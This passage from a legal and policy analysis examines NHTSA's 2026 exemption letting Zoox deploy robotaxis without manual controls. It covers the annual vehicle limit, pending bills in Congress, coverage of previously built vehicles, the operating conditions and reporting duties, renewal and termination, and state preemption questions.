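A companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), reuses the name of the 2017 act. As Representative Bob Latta introduced it, the bill would reduce the need for exemptions but leave the limit of 2,500 unchanged. For a vehicle that only an ADS can drive, no safety standard could require manual controls or equipment "intended only to support a human driver". But passengers would need a way to make the vehicle stop safely so that they could get out.

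This would make the limit irrelevant to most of the equipment Zoox leaves out, including the brake pedal and mirrors. It might not help with the windshield, because the glass standard also protects passengers. If Zoox kept its current glass, the limit would probably still apply to every vehicle with it.

The bill would require more evidence about driving than the current exemption process does. Before selling or deploying a vehicle with an ADS, a manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case arguing that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to cover how the system detects pedestrians, deals with emergency vehicles and recognizes conditions it cannot handle. Companies would also have to report crashes, and their mileage every quarter. But manufacturers would write and certify their own safety cases, and NHTSA would see one only if it asked. A company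 could build an unlimited number of vehicles without the advance review that Zoox went through for 2,500 a year.

Another part of the bill would let NHTSA authorize limited commercial service, including public rides, during testing of non-compliant vehicles. The agency could limit the number of vehicles, their mileage or their revenue in each area to keep testing from becoming "de facto deployment". The bill would leave the number of vehicles to NHTSA instead of fixing it in the statute.

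Tesla and Honda both praised the SELF DRIVE Act, Fox News reported, but a subcommittee advanced it in February by only 12 votes to 11. That narrow margin helps explain why the full committee left autonomous vehicle provisions out of the vehicle safety bill it approved 48 to 1 in May. By mid-June its members still had no bipartisan agreement on the act, according to Peters and colleagues, although the committee's leaders said they would keep trying to add it to the larger bill that funds roads and transit. The Senate Commerce Committee was also reportedly preparing its own legislation.

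| Proposal | Vehicles in a 12-month period | Main safeguards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | 25,000, rising to 100,000 | Crash information; temporary bar on crashworthiness exemptions | Passed the House, then lapsed |
| AV START Act, 2017 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 | Safety evaluation reports | Approved by a Senate committee, then lapsed |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, February 2026 text | 90,000 | Guidance on proving equivalent safety | Full committee approved the bill in May, apparently without this provision |
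| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | 2,500, but fewer vehicles would need exemptions | Safety case; crash and mileage reports | Advanced by a subcommittee; no bipartisan agreement by June |

The Trump administration also wants a higher limit or none. On 22 July 2026, eight days before NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps", according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). His letter also called for mandatory safety management systems (formal company procedures for finding and controlling risks) and for national data-sharing.

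Fischer saw the replacement of the surface transportation funding law, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026, as an opportunity for Congress to add provisions on autonomous vehicles. The House transportation committee had already approved a replacement, the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2, but the bill's safety-case rules for trucks would not affect the exemption limit. Baker Donelson wrote after the Zoox decision that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled "for now". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any of the 2026 bills that have not become law by then.

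### Whether Congress should raise the limit

A numerical limit is a strange response to a finding that a vehicle is safe, because if the first 2,500 robotaxis are at least as safe as compliant cars, the next one off the same production line is too. The limit also does little to control bad driving by the automated driving system, which is the risk that worries most critics. Zoox is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year because they lack pedals, but Waymo can put its system in any number of cars that have them.

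This difference pushes companies towards converting ordinary cars, even where a new design might work better for passengers. Designing a vehicle and equipping a factory costs roughly the same for 2,500 vehicles as for 50,000, so a low limit makes each purpose-built vehicle more expensive. Covington described NHTSA's exemption process as "long viewed as a roadblock" for manufacturers, and the limit is the part of that process that NHTSA cannot change.

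Supporters of a higher limit can also argue that larger fleets would produce better evidence. Crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million vehicle miles. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 2,500 would cover 125 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would be involved in one or two fatal crashes. To show with reasonable confidence that its robotaxis had a lower death rate, Zoox would need more than 250 million miles without a death, which would take the full fleet at least two years. In practice it would need longer, because it has to build the fleet first and the death rate on city streets differs from the national average. A fleet of 90,000 would cover 250 million miles in about three weeks.

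But the same calculation is also a reason for caution. A fleet of 90,000 would drive 4.5 billion miles a year, which would lead to about 50 deaths if it were as safe as human drivers. If it were twice as dangerous, about 50 more people would die each year. With 2,500 vehicles, there would be one or two additional deaths a year. Less serious crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so many problems can still show up in a small fleet before a larger one is on the road.

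The argument for keeping the limit is that NHTSA still has a lot to learn about how well the ADS drives. Every vehicle in the fleet runs the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them. Zoox can correct software across its fleet quickly once it finds a problem, but replacing faulty equipment, such as the wrong kind of glass, in tens of thousands of vehicles would take much longer.

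A low limit also gives companies a reason to seek new standards that would apply to everyone. If the limit were 90,000 vehicles a year, an exemption could cover all production of a fairly popular car. Some manufacturers might then have little reason to care whether NHTSA finished rewriting its rules, and conditions negotiated with individual companies would replace national standards.

The argument for keeping the limit is stronger while no company is close to reaching it. Zoox would gain nothing from a limit of 90,000 in its first months with 105 vehicles, and the public would lose a safeguard that does not depend on NHTSA's judgment. Once Zoox can use its full allowance and has a good record over many millions of miles, it will be harder to justify holding it to a limit set in 1972. A limit that rose with a fleet's safety record would then be better than 2,500 or a flat 90,000. NHTSA plans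 to expand where and how Zoox may operate as its technology matures, but it cannot raise the vehicle limit unless Congress changes the law.

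## Whether robotaxis built before the exemption are covered

Zoox already had 105 robotaxis when NHTSA granted the exemption. Until then, NHTSA's regulations limited a Part 555 exemption to vehicles made on or after the date it took effect, which would have let Zoox charge fares only in newly built ones. NHTSA removed that limit on 31 July 2026, the same day the exemption began. The agency can now cover older vehicles, but it does not state in its official summary of the grant whether it has covered Zoox's.

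Zoox had been running its fleet under demonstration exemptions, which prohibit fares. InsideEVs noted that the first, granted in August 2025, did not cover cars built afterward. NHTSA's investigation of Zoox covered 64 vehicles when it closed that month, including some the company had taken off public roads. At least 41 of the 105 vehicles must therefore be newer, and Zoox needed separate permission to run them.

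### Where the restriction came from

The restriction was in section 555.7(f) of the regulations. Under the version that eCFR displayed in mid-July 2026, an exemption took effect when NHTSA published the grant and applied to vehicles "manufactured on and after the effective date". NHTSA could choose a later effective date, but the wording did not let it include vehicles built before the exemption took effect.

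NHTSA added this provision in October 1974, 21 months after it adopted Part 555. It said exemptions should not have a "retroactive effect" that could excuse a company for having violated the Safety Act by making non-compliant vehicles. The statute, section 30113, however, does not specify when the manufacturer must have built the vehicles.

In October 2021, Timothy Goodman, a lawyer for an unnamed maker of automated vehicles, asked NHTSA whether a Part 555 exemption could include vehicles the company was already testing. The company was testing these non-compliant vehicles on public roads under the testing exception for established manufacturers, and it planned to apply for the exemption to deploy identical vehicles commercially.

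Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's chief counsel, replied in May 2022 that the idea was logical but that the regulation prevented it. Carlson first addressed the statute, which requires a company using the testing exception to agree not to sell the vehicles afterwards. Carlson thought Congress wanted to stop companies from selling test vehicles that were less safe than compliant ones, but would not have wanted to block the sale of a test vehicle if NHTSA had found identical vehicles safe enough to sell.

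Section 555.7(f) was a bigger obstacle. Carlson accepted that the concern from 1974 might not apply, because the company had not broken the law by testing its vehicles. But the provision was "unambiguous as written", and NHTSA preferred to change it through a rulemaking, which would let the public comment first. Carlson told Goodman how to petition for one but did not promise that the agency would agree.

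### What the interim final rule changes

Four years later, NHTSA made the change through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule removes the language limiting exemptions to vehicles made on or after the exemption's effective date. NHTSA says that the statute lets the Administrator decide which vehicles an exemption covers, and that the regulations now reflect this. The change also applies to exemptions from the federal bumper standard. The rule also ends a requirement to submit three copies of each application and provides for electronic filing.

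On this argument, the agency's regulation had taken away part of the discretion that Congress gave it. The text of section 30113 supports this, since nothing in it suggests that a car built on 30 July should be ineligible when an identical one built on 1 August qualifies.

How NHTSA should use its discretion is less clear. Carlson's reasoning applied to vehicles that were on the road lawfully, so it easily extends to a vehicle with a demonstration exemption, but not to one whose manufacturer ignored the ban on non-compliant vehicles. NHTSA's summary of the rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the Administrator could apparently include either kind.

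However, an exemption that begins on 31 July 2026 can make it lawful to carry paying passengers in a 2024 vehicle from that date, while leaving NHTSA free to seek penalties for how the manufacturer used the vehicle before. The 1974 provision prevented retroactive forgiveness by excluding older vehicles altogether, which was simple but broader than necessary. NHTSA can now address retroactive forgiveness in the wording of each grant.

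The agency does not seem to have made older vehicles automatically eligible. In the application guidance released with the rule, it still says an exemption "generally exempts vehicles manufactured on and after the effective date". Its questions about quantity cover how many vehicles applicants want to produce during the exemption's "manufacturing period", not how many they have already built. An applicant with an existing fleet would be wise to ask explicitly for those vehicles to be covered.

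### Why NHTSA's decision to act first is open to challenge

Federal agencies normally have to propose a change to their regulations and consider comments before adopting it. They can skip this step for good cause, meaning that advance comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but they must explain their reasons in the rule. A separate exception for purely procedural rules would easily cover the change from three paper copies to electronic filing. It fits the main change less well, because the main change affects which vehicles a company may lawfully put into service.

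The official summary of the rule gives no reason for acting before taking comments, but NHTSA may have done so because Zoox's first demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026, four days after the new exemption began. If NHTSA had proposed the change in July and waited for comments, Zoox could have had permission to run a taxi service but no eligible vehicles.

That would be a weak justification for skipping comments. NHTSA had known about the problem since at least May 2022, and it had Zoox's application for more than eleven months. It could have extended the demonstration exemption while it considered comments on the rule, although Zoox would have had to keep rides in those vehicles free. Courts tend to be skeptical when an agency relies on urgency it could have avoided. If a court set the rule aside, any exemption for older vehicles that depended on the rule would be in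 doubt.

The public also had little chance to raise the issue during the review of Zoox's application. When NHTSA requested comments in March 2026, it did not ask whether an exemption should cover Zoox's existing fleet. The old restriction was still in force, so commenters had good reason to assume those vehicles were ineligible.

NHTSA set a deadline of 31 August 2026 for comments on the interim rule, then extended it to 30 September after the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' group, asked for more time. The rule remained in force in the meantime. NHTSA committed to issuing a final rule that responds to the comments and makes any appropriate changes.

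### Whether the Zoox grant includes the existing fleet

The official summary of the grant says NHTSA is allowing Zoox "to manufacture and deploy commercially" a passenger car that does not meet certain standards. That wording most naturally describes vehicles Zoox has yet to build, though it does not expressly exclude those already built. In its 30 July announcement, NHTSA listed the Zoox exemption and the interim rule as separate actions and did not say it had used one to extend the other.

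The timing suggests that the exemption covers robotaxis built before it was granted. NHTSA published the rule and the grant on the same day, when Zoox already had a fleet that could benefit. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the rule allows a new Part 555 exemption to cover vehicles that previously had demonstration exemptions. Zoox's existing fleet fits that description, but Sidley does not say that the Zoox grant covers it.

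NHTSA probably intended the exemption to cover at least part of the existing fleet. Otherwise, Zoox could charge for rides in new robotaxis but offer only free rides in older ones of the same design, which would be odd. But this is an inference from the timing, and the terms of the grant notice (91 FR 48494) determine which vehicles are covered.

Even if the grant covers older vehicles, it may not cover all of them. The finding of equivalent safety applies to the vehicle Zoox described in its application, and companies often change parts between early and later production. Carlson's 2022 reasoning depended on the test vehicles being identical to the ones that would receive the exemption. NHTSA says the 2025 demonstration exemption left out certain 2023 vehicles. Before allowing fares in an older vehicle, NHTSA would need to know that any differences from the current design did not make it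 less safe.

Zoox would also have to relabel the vehicles. Part 555 requires a certification label that states the vehicle meets the federal standards except for those listed, and gives the exemption number. A similar statement must appear on the windshield or a side window. The manufacturer must send NHTSA a sample of the certification label within 30 days of learning that the exemption was granted.

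Any older vehicles the grant covers would be subject to its terms, including the Operational Authorization that sets out where and how Zoox may run them. Federal permission alone does not allow Zoox to charge passengers. After the grant, Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox was working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides.

### How older vehicles count toward the annual limit

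If Zoox's 105 vehicles count toward its first-year allowance of 2,500, they would take up about 4 percent of it. That depends on whether NHTSA counts a vehicle when Zoox builds it or when Zoox first deploys it under the exemption. The choice made little difference under the old regulation, because Zoox would have had to build and deploy the vehicles after the grant, but it matters much more under the interim rule.

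| Counting method | New vehicles Zoox could add in the first year, if the grant includes all 105 | What could happen to 4,000 vehicles built before a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Date of manufacture | 2,500, because the older vehicles would not count | The company could deploy all 4,000 at once |
| First commercial deployment | 2,395, because the older vehicles would count | The company could deploy 2,500 in the first year and 1,500 in the second |

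Counting by date of manufacture would let a company avoid the limit by building its fleet before the exemption began. That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which limits the number of vehicles sold, rather than built, in a 12-month period. NHTSA already treats commercial deployment as equivalent to a sale, so the sensible approach is to count a vehicle built before the exemption when it first enters commercial service. The phrase "manufacturing period" in the application guidance does not fit this approach well, and NHTSA could correct it when it revises the guidance.

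### Building vehicles before approval

The old restriction gave companies a strong reason not to build vehicles until NHTSA granted an exemption, because they could never put vehicles built earlier into commercial service under it. They could use those vehicles for testing or demonstrations if they had permission. Sidley expects the interim rule to let companies start production before NHTSA grants an exemption.

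Building vehicles before the exemption is granted could save a successful applicant a lot of time. NHTSA took 343 days, or 49 weeks, to decide on Zoox's application. A factory building ten vehicles a week during a review of that length would have 490 ready on the day of the grant. NHTSA says a manufacturer can begin commercial deployment immediately under its first Operational Authorization, but a company with no finished vehicles gains little from that. Building early also helps with the annual limit, since a company cannot carry the unused part of its first-year limit into the second year.

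If NHTSA refuses, the company will be left with vehicles that it cannot sell in the United States or use for paid rides. Adding a steering wheel and pedals to a car designed without them could cost more than the car is worth. Some risk remains even with approval, because NHTSA could limit the exemption to future vehicles or require a change to the equipment. For example, replacing the windshields on 490 finished cars costs much more than changing the order for cars not yet built. Zoox, as a subsidiary of Amazon, can afford this risk more easily than a small startup can.

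Building early also carries some legal risk. The Safety Act prohibits making a non-compliant vehicle "for sale", and NHTSA cannot remove that prohibition by amending Part 555. A company that plans to keep its robotaxis can argue that it is not making them for sale. However, NHTSA treated selling and commercial deployment as equivalent when it found Zoox eligible for an exemption. If it read the prohibition the same way, building a commercial fleet before approval could itself violate the Act.

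A company with many finished vehicles could also press NHTSA for a quick decision by pointing to idle cars and threatened jobs. Those losses have no bearing on whether a vehicle is as safe as a compliant one, so they should not affect an application like Zoox's. They could matter for an exemption based on economic hardship, because the applicant can rely on the harm a denial would cause it. A small manufacturer could increase that harm by building vehicles first, although it would still have to show that it had tried in good faith to comply.

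The rule may also make companies less wary of certifying a vehicle that might not comply. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reported in September that Tesla had self-certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs, and contrasted this with Zoox's decision to ask for permission. But Zoox had also self-certified its vehicle at first, and applied for an exemption only after NHTSA had investigated it. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercabs do not comply, Tesla could still face a recall or penalties. But a later Part 555 exemption could now cover the cars Tesla had already built, which the old regulation did not allow.

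NHTSA could reduce this problem in the final rule by covering previously built vehicles only if they were already on the road lawfully, under the testing exception or a demonstration exemption. Zoox could still convert its demonstration fleet, and a company that put non-compliant vehicles into service without permission could not get them covered by applying later. The drawback is that vehicles built during a review and kept off the road would need separate treatment, since they would have had no earlier permission.

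## The conditions NHTSA attached, and how long the exemption lasts

Section 30113 lets NHTSA grant an exemption "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate", and Congress did not list what those terms may cover. NHTSA's grant notice for Zoox includes a permanent condition that places the exempted vehicles under continuing federal oversight. The detailed rules are in the Operational Authorization, which NHTSA can revise. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) quotes a promise that regulation would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances".

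This approach makes practical sense because terms that suit a cautious launch would be needlessly strict once the ADS improved. In a letter to manufacturers, NHTSA (2025) described writing fixed terms for a vehicle's whole lifespan as "challenging and time-intensive".

The legal case is also fairly strong. NHTSA argues that the statute does not require fixed terms or prescribe how the agency must carry them out. The Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency flexibility.

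NHTSA had to find that the exemption was in the public interest, and it presumably relied partly on the initial restrictions. If it later lifts an important one, such as the ban on driving in bad weather, a court could ask whether the agency needs a new finding and a new comment period. NHTSA would probably answer that the permanent oversight condition has not changed.

### The conditions on Zoox

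The law firm Baker Donelson has published the most detailed account of the conditions, and Carrier Management reported several others.

| Condition | When it applies | Timing, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing oversight through Operational Authorizations | Whenever an exempted vehicle operates | Life of the vehicle |
| Trained remote assistants available | Whenever vehicles operate | At all times |
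| Remote operators located in the United States | Whenever they work on the fleet | At all times |
| No driving in adverse weather | When bad weather arrives | Until it clears |
| No passengers under eight without a companion | Every trip | At all times |
| Published maps of where the vehicles operate | Wherever Zoox runs them | No deadline reported |
| No sale of the vehicles to the public | Every exempted vehicle | No end date reported |
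| Incident reports, with crash data, video and police reports | A crash or an inappropriate stop | Within set periods |
| Reports on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations | Normal operation | Monthly |
| Disclosure of major software and hardware releases | Each milestone release | No number of days reported |
| Stopping the whole fleet | An imminent safety risk | When NHTSA orders it |

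Baker Donelson does not separate the conditions in the grant notice from those in the first Operational Authorization. Terms in the grant notice bind a vehicle for life, but NHTSA can change the terms in an authorization at any time. NHTSA plans to use authorizations for rules such as those about weather, places and speeds.

Several conditions resemble those in the 2025 demonstration exemption, and NHTSA says it based the new approach on its experience with such exemptions. The rule on children appears looser. In 2025 Zoox could not carry anyone under eight, but now a young child is apparently allowed to ride with a companion.

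The remote assistants, whom Zoox calls "TeleGuidance tacticians", were Zoox employees under the demonstration exemption, according to NHTSA's letter granting it. Audio contact with their supervision center was possible at any time. The requirement that remote operators work in the United States makes it easier for NHTSA to inspect their workplace and interview them after a crash. It matters less for safety than the number of vehicles each operator handles, since one assistant in Nevada responsible for 100 robotaxis would satisfy it. NHTSA asks future applicants for that number, but Baker Donelson's summary does not give one for Zoox.

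The ban on sales makes the other conditions much easier to enforce. NHTSA can order one company to keep its fleet off the road in a storm or to send video of a crash. If Zoox sold its vehicles, NHTSA would have to impose the same duties on each new owner, possibly for many years.

### Reports beyond the Standing General Order

Zoox already had to report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which applies to specified companies with automated driving systems or certain driver-assistance systems. Before that order, NHTSA learned of such crashes from news stories, police referrals or companies that chose to contact it. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

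NHTSA narrowed the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash involving an ADS, such as one that kills someone, strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. They must include less serious crashes in a monthly report if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS, about 18 a week across the industry, and another 787 involving driver-assistance systems. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its contacts with the companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The order has therefore been useful, but NHTSA usually learns of a problem only after a crash.

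| | Standing General Order | Zoox's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that NHTSA names in the order | Zoox |
| Events | Crashes | Crashes, inappropriate stops, disengagements, lane departures and citations |
| Deadline | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for others | Set periods for incidents, monthly for operations |
| Changes to the vehicle | No regular notice | Disclosure of major software and hardware releases |
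| Publication | NHTSA posts crash reports online | NHTSA posts the authorizations, but has made no similar promise about the reports |

The additional reports cover events that can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance without touching another vehicle, so the general order would not require a report. Under the 2025 demonstration exemption, Zoox had to report a vehicle stuck in a lane for more than two minutes. Carrier Management's phrase "inappropriate stops" suggests that NHTSA has kept a similar rule, though perhaps with a different threshold.

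A disengagement usually means that the ADS stops driving and a human takes over, a definition that comes from test cars with a person behind the wheel. Nobody inside a Zoox vehicle can take over, so a disengagement more likely ends with the vehicle stopped and staff dealing with it from outside. NHTSA should therefore be careful about comparing Zoox's disengagement figures with those of companies that test with human drivers.

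Interpreting the reports also requires knowing how many miles the vehicles drive. Ten lane departures in a month would be alarming over 5,000 miles but much less so over a million. The general order does not collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and Baker Donelson's list of monthly items does not include it. NHTSA could ask Zoox for mileage separately, but outsiders would still struggle to interpret the counts unless the agency or the company published both the counts and the mileage.

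Zoox must also disclose its software releases to NHTSA, which ordinary carmakers have to do only as part of a recall. If Zoox's vehicles start stopping in odd places in the week after an update, NHTSA can connect the behavior to the update. NHTSA will also know from the disclosures that data from earlier months may no longer reflect how the fleet drives.

### How an Operational Authorization works

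NHTSA's interim guidance sets out the process, which the agency also used for Zoox.

1. The company describes its first planned operations. NHTSA suggests that it include maps, routes, speeds, operating hours, the weather in which the ADS can work and the staff who will support the fleet.
2. NHTSA discusses the conditions with the company before granting the exemption. Its stated aim is to put safety first while "not unduly burdening the applicant".
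3. NHTSA issues the first authorization at the same time as it publishes the grant. The company can begin commercial service at once, as far as this part of federal law is concerned.
4. The company operates under those terms and sends in its reports.
5. When the company wants to do more, it asks for a change. NHTSA can approve the request by issuing a modified authorization.

A request can concern new places, new vehicle capabilities or the existing terms. NHTSA can also act without a request if a safety problem appears. It could set a top speed for each area or cap the number of vehicles on the road, as it did in the 2025 demonstration exemption. Such a cap could keep the fleet well below what the annual limit allows.

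An authorization would not be enough if Zoox removed equipment that a ninth standard requires. Zoox would need another exemption under section 30113, with a comment period. NHTSA also could not use an authorization to make the exemption last longer than the statute allows.

Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in the second week of August 2026, less than two weeks after the grant, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Baker Donelson's account of the first set of conditions covers staffing, weather, young passengers and reporting, but not speed limits, street boundaries or starting fleet size.

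NHTSA posts each authorization in the public docket, so anyone can compare successive versions and see what the agency relaxed. But it posts them only after making its decision, whereas the company discusses the conditions with NHTSA before the grant. The public's only chance to comment beforehand was the March request for comments, in which NHTSA (2026) asked about "potential terms and conditions" without offering a draft.

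### The two-year maximum and renewal

Zoox's exemption runs from 31 July 2026 through 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA's official record of the grant. Two years is the maximum that section 30113(e) allows for an exemption based on equivalent overall safety.

The statute allows renewals, each for up to two years, and sets no limit on how many a company may receive. To renew, Zoox must apply again and satisfy the same legal tests. It must also tell NHTSA how many vehicles it sold under the first exemption, which for Zoox means how many it deployed. For a vehicle with an ADS, NHTSA suggests describing any hardware or software changes since the previous grant.

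Under section 555.8 of the regulations, if Zoox submits a renewal application with the required contents at least 60 days before the exemption ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA grants or denies the renewal. For an exemption that ends on 31 July 2028, the deadline for this protection is 1 June 2028. If Zoox applied later, the exemption could end before NHTSA decided.

NHTSA took 343 days to decide the first application. If a renewal filed on 1 June 2028 took as long, NHTSA would decide on 10 May 2029, more than nine months after the original end date. Zoox could keep adding vehicles during those months. If the annual limit still applied, it could deploy up to 2,500 more, for a possible total of 7,500 before NHTSA ruled.

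That is hard to reconcile with a statute that allows no more than two years at a time. But the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, has a similar rule for licenses, and it defines a license to include a "statutory exemption". The rule prevents a company from losing its business because an agency is slow, but it also means that delay benefits the company even if its safety record has got worse.

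If NHTSA again took 343 days to decide, Zoox would need to apply by about 23 August 2027 to have a decision before the original end date. At that point, the agency would have little more than a year of paid service to examine. A later application would contain more evidence, and under the 60-day rule Zoox has no strong reason to apply early.

The public can also formally comment again at renewal, because a renewal application follows the same process as the first one. By 2028, commenters should have two years of crash reports covering paid rides, which commenters on the original application did not have.

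### Vehicles still on the road when the exemption ends

The two-year limit applies to how long Zoox can produce exempted vehicles, not how long each vehicle can stay in service. NHTSA refers to the "manufacturing period" of an exemption and says that vehicles made under it remain subject to the terms of the grant notice for life. If the exemption simply expired, Zoox would have to stop adding vehicles but could apparently keep running those it had already deployed.

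NHTSA's responsibility would continue too. If a robotaxi entered service in July 2028 and lasted five years, Zoox would have to follow the current Operational Authorization until 2033, and NHTSA would need staff throughout that time to read the reports and consider changes. Under the demonstration exemption, by contrast, Zoox's permission to use the listed vehicles ended on a fixed date unless NHTSA extended it.

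It is less clear whether the exemption covers a vehicle that Zoox finishes shortly before the end date and deploys shortly after it. The guidance favors Zoox, because the company would have made the vehicle during the manufacturing period. But NHTSA treats commercial deployment as equivalent to a sale, which could suggest that the vehicle must also enter service before the end date. The wording of the grant notice controls, and Zoox can avoid the problem by deploying its last vehicles before that date.

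Each exempted vehicle also keeps the labels that Part 555 requires, which must list the waived standards by number and title. A rider who reads that a robotaxi is exempt from "Occupant crash protection" may reasonably assume it lacks proper airbags or belts, although that waiver probably concerns only a warning label. A short description of the missing equipment would be more useful, and section 30113(h) lets NHTSA require a label that either names or describes each standard.

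### Suspending or ending the exemption

NHTSA can terminate or modify the exemption if it no longer serves the public interest and the purposes of the Safety Act, or if the company obtained it with false, fraudulent or misleading information. NHTSA can start the process itself, or anyone with an interest in the matter can petition for it. Part 552 of NHTSA's regulations gives the agency 120 days to grant or deny a petition, and the agency publishes notices in the Federal Register.

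NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management that "we have the ability to pull the exemption if we see major safety issues". NHTSA would probably act on the Operational Authorization first, which, according to Baker Donelson, it can modify, suspend or revoke at its discretion. Without a valid authorization, Zoox could not run the vehicles commercially, even if the exemption remained in force.

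This matters most if the problem affects robotaxis already on the road. NHTSA's guidance does not explain what ending an exemption early would mean for vehicles already made under it. The agency can avoid that question by suspending the authorization, which covers the whole fleet. It could also stop service only in one city or only at night.

The fastest measure is an order requiring Zoox to stop every vehicle when NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk. Baker Donelson calls this a "kill switch", though by its description Zoox, not NHTSA, would stop the fleet. Such an order is valuable because every vehicle runs the same software. But hundreds of robotaxis stopping immediately could block streets, so a safe order would usually need to let them finish their trips or pull over first.

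The Administrative Procedure Act limits NHTSA's discretion. Before withdrawing or suspending a license, an agency must normally give written notice of the facts and a chance to correct the problem. It can skip this step if the company acted willfully or if public safety requires faster action. NHTSA could therefore act at once after a series of dangerous crashes, but Zoox could probably insist on a warning first if the problem were repeated late filing of its monthly reports.

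People who want NHTSA to end the exemption face a more basic difficulty in getting evidence. They can use the published crash reports, but the video, disengagement figures and details of software releases go to NHTSA. Zoox asked the agency to keep parts of its original application confidential and may do the same with these reports. If NHTSA agrees, a petitioner could have trouble proving a pattern that the agency can see in them.

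### Whether adjustable conditions replace a driving standard

NHTSA has no performance standard for an ADS, so it has to rely on the conditions for much of what a standard would otherwise cover. The conditions have one advantage over a standard, because a new federal safety standard generally applies only to vehicles built after it takes effect. A standard issued in 2029 would not cover robotaxis that Zoox deployed in 2027, but NHTSA could use an authorization to apply what it had learned to those vehicles.

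Conditions are also faster to change. NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on ADS performance requirements. Meanwhile, it can use conditions to keep Zoox out of heavy rain or off fast roads. If the ADS has a weakness, a small service area and low speeds should reduce the harm.

These conditions limit the public's risk but don't establish how well the vehicle drives. Baker Donelson describes the exemption as part of a shift toward "demonstrated performance", which is generous because, in the firm's account, Zoox has to report lane departures but there is no maximum number allowed. NHTSA also hasn't published a test for deciding when the technology is mature enough for an authorization to expand.

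Without such a test, expansion depends heavily on the judgment of whoever runs the agency. One administrator might require a million miles without a serious crash before approving a new city, while another might accept a good presentation and three months without incident. Zoox also has reason to want clear criteria, because it plans to build thousands of vehicles without knowing what safety record would let it use them in more places.

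Companies currently fill much of this gap themselves. Axios reported that developers largely determine when their cars are safe enough to operate on their own, and that the public knows very little about how they decide. Zoox published its safety framework as it began charging passengers, which is better than keeping it private, but Zoox wrote the framework and decided for itself that it had complied. NHTSA's abandoned AV STEP program would have required independent assessments of ADS safety processes, but the new guidance only invites applicants to submit any they already have.

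The transportation unions that opposed the application got part of what they wanted, including a requirement for federal approval of changes in where or how the vehicles operate. They had also asked for a report each time a human intervened remotely. Monthly reports on disengagements may not cover every such intervention, since a remote assistant can suggest a route around an obstacle without the ADS disengaging. The unions' main request was an industry-wide standard, which conditions on Zoox cannot provide because Waymo has no exemption to which NHTSA could attach similar terms.

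NHTSA could ask Zoox for a safety case as a condition of expanding into another city, without waiting for a new federal standard. It could model this on a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which the United States voted for on 24 June 2026 along with China, Japan and European countries, according to NHTSA. The draft on which the agency sought comments in January included a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. The vote does not make these requirements binding in the United States.

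Requiring a minimum driving score would be legally harder, because Zoox could cite NHTSA's own statements in the grant about the limits of its authority. NHTSA has more authority to restrict where the vehicles go and to require information about them. It could start by publishing the monthly figures with the mileage, along with the record it expects from Zoox before allowing it to expand.

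## What states and other federal powers still control

NHTSA's exemption lets Zoox put its vehicle into commercial service, but Zoox still needs permission from each state where it wants to run a taxi business. On the day of the announcement, Claims Journal reported that Zoox could charge its riders "subject to state and local approvals". Zoox also still has duties under parts of the Safety Act unrelated to exemptions, including the duty to recall vehicles with dangerous defects.

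### Whether a state could require a steering wheel

Traditionally, the federal government regulates how companies build vehicles, while states license drivers, write traffic laws and regulate taxi companies. An automated driving system (ADS) blurs this division because it is a part of the vehicle that does the driver's job.

Under the Safety Act's preemption clause, section 30103(b) of title 49, when a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. A state could not, for example, require cars to stop from 100 km/h within 60 meters while FMVSS No. 135 allows 70. The clause makes an exception for vehicles that a government obtains for its own use, which might let a city transit agency require steering wheels in its own shuttles.

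It is hard to say whether federal law would preempt a state law requiring a steering wheel in every robotaxi. No federal standard requires a steering wheel, so the state could argue that its law has no federal standard to conflict with. Zoox would cite NHTSA's 2022 rule on occupant protection.

The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on similar arguments. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), it rejected a state-law claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag, because NHTSA had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. In Williamson v. Mazda (2011), it allowed a claim about the type of seat belt, because giving manufacturers that choice was not a significant federal objective. Zoox probably has the better case under this test, since the 2022 rule was about vehicles without manual controls. A state could reply that NHTSA left the brake pedal requirement in place, which suggests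 that promoting such vehicles was not a significant objective.

FMVSS No. 135 requires a brake pedal, so a state law requiring one would match the federal standard and appear to be allowed. But NHTSA has exempted Zoox from the federal requirement, and a state law without a similar exemption would still keep its vehicles off the road. Section 30113 does not settle whether the exemption counts as part of the federal rule. A court would probably decide that it does, in which case the state law would no longer be identical to the federal rule.

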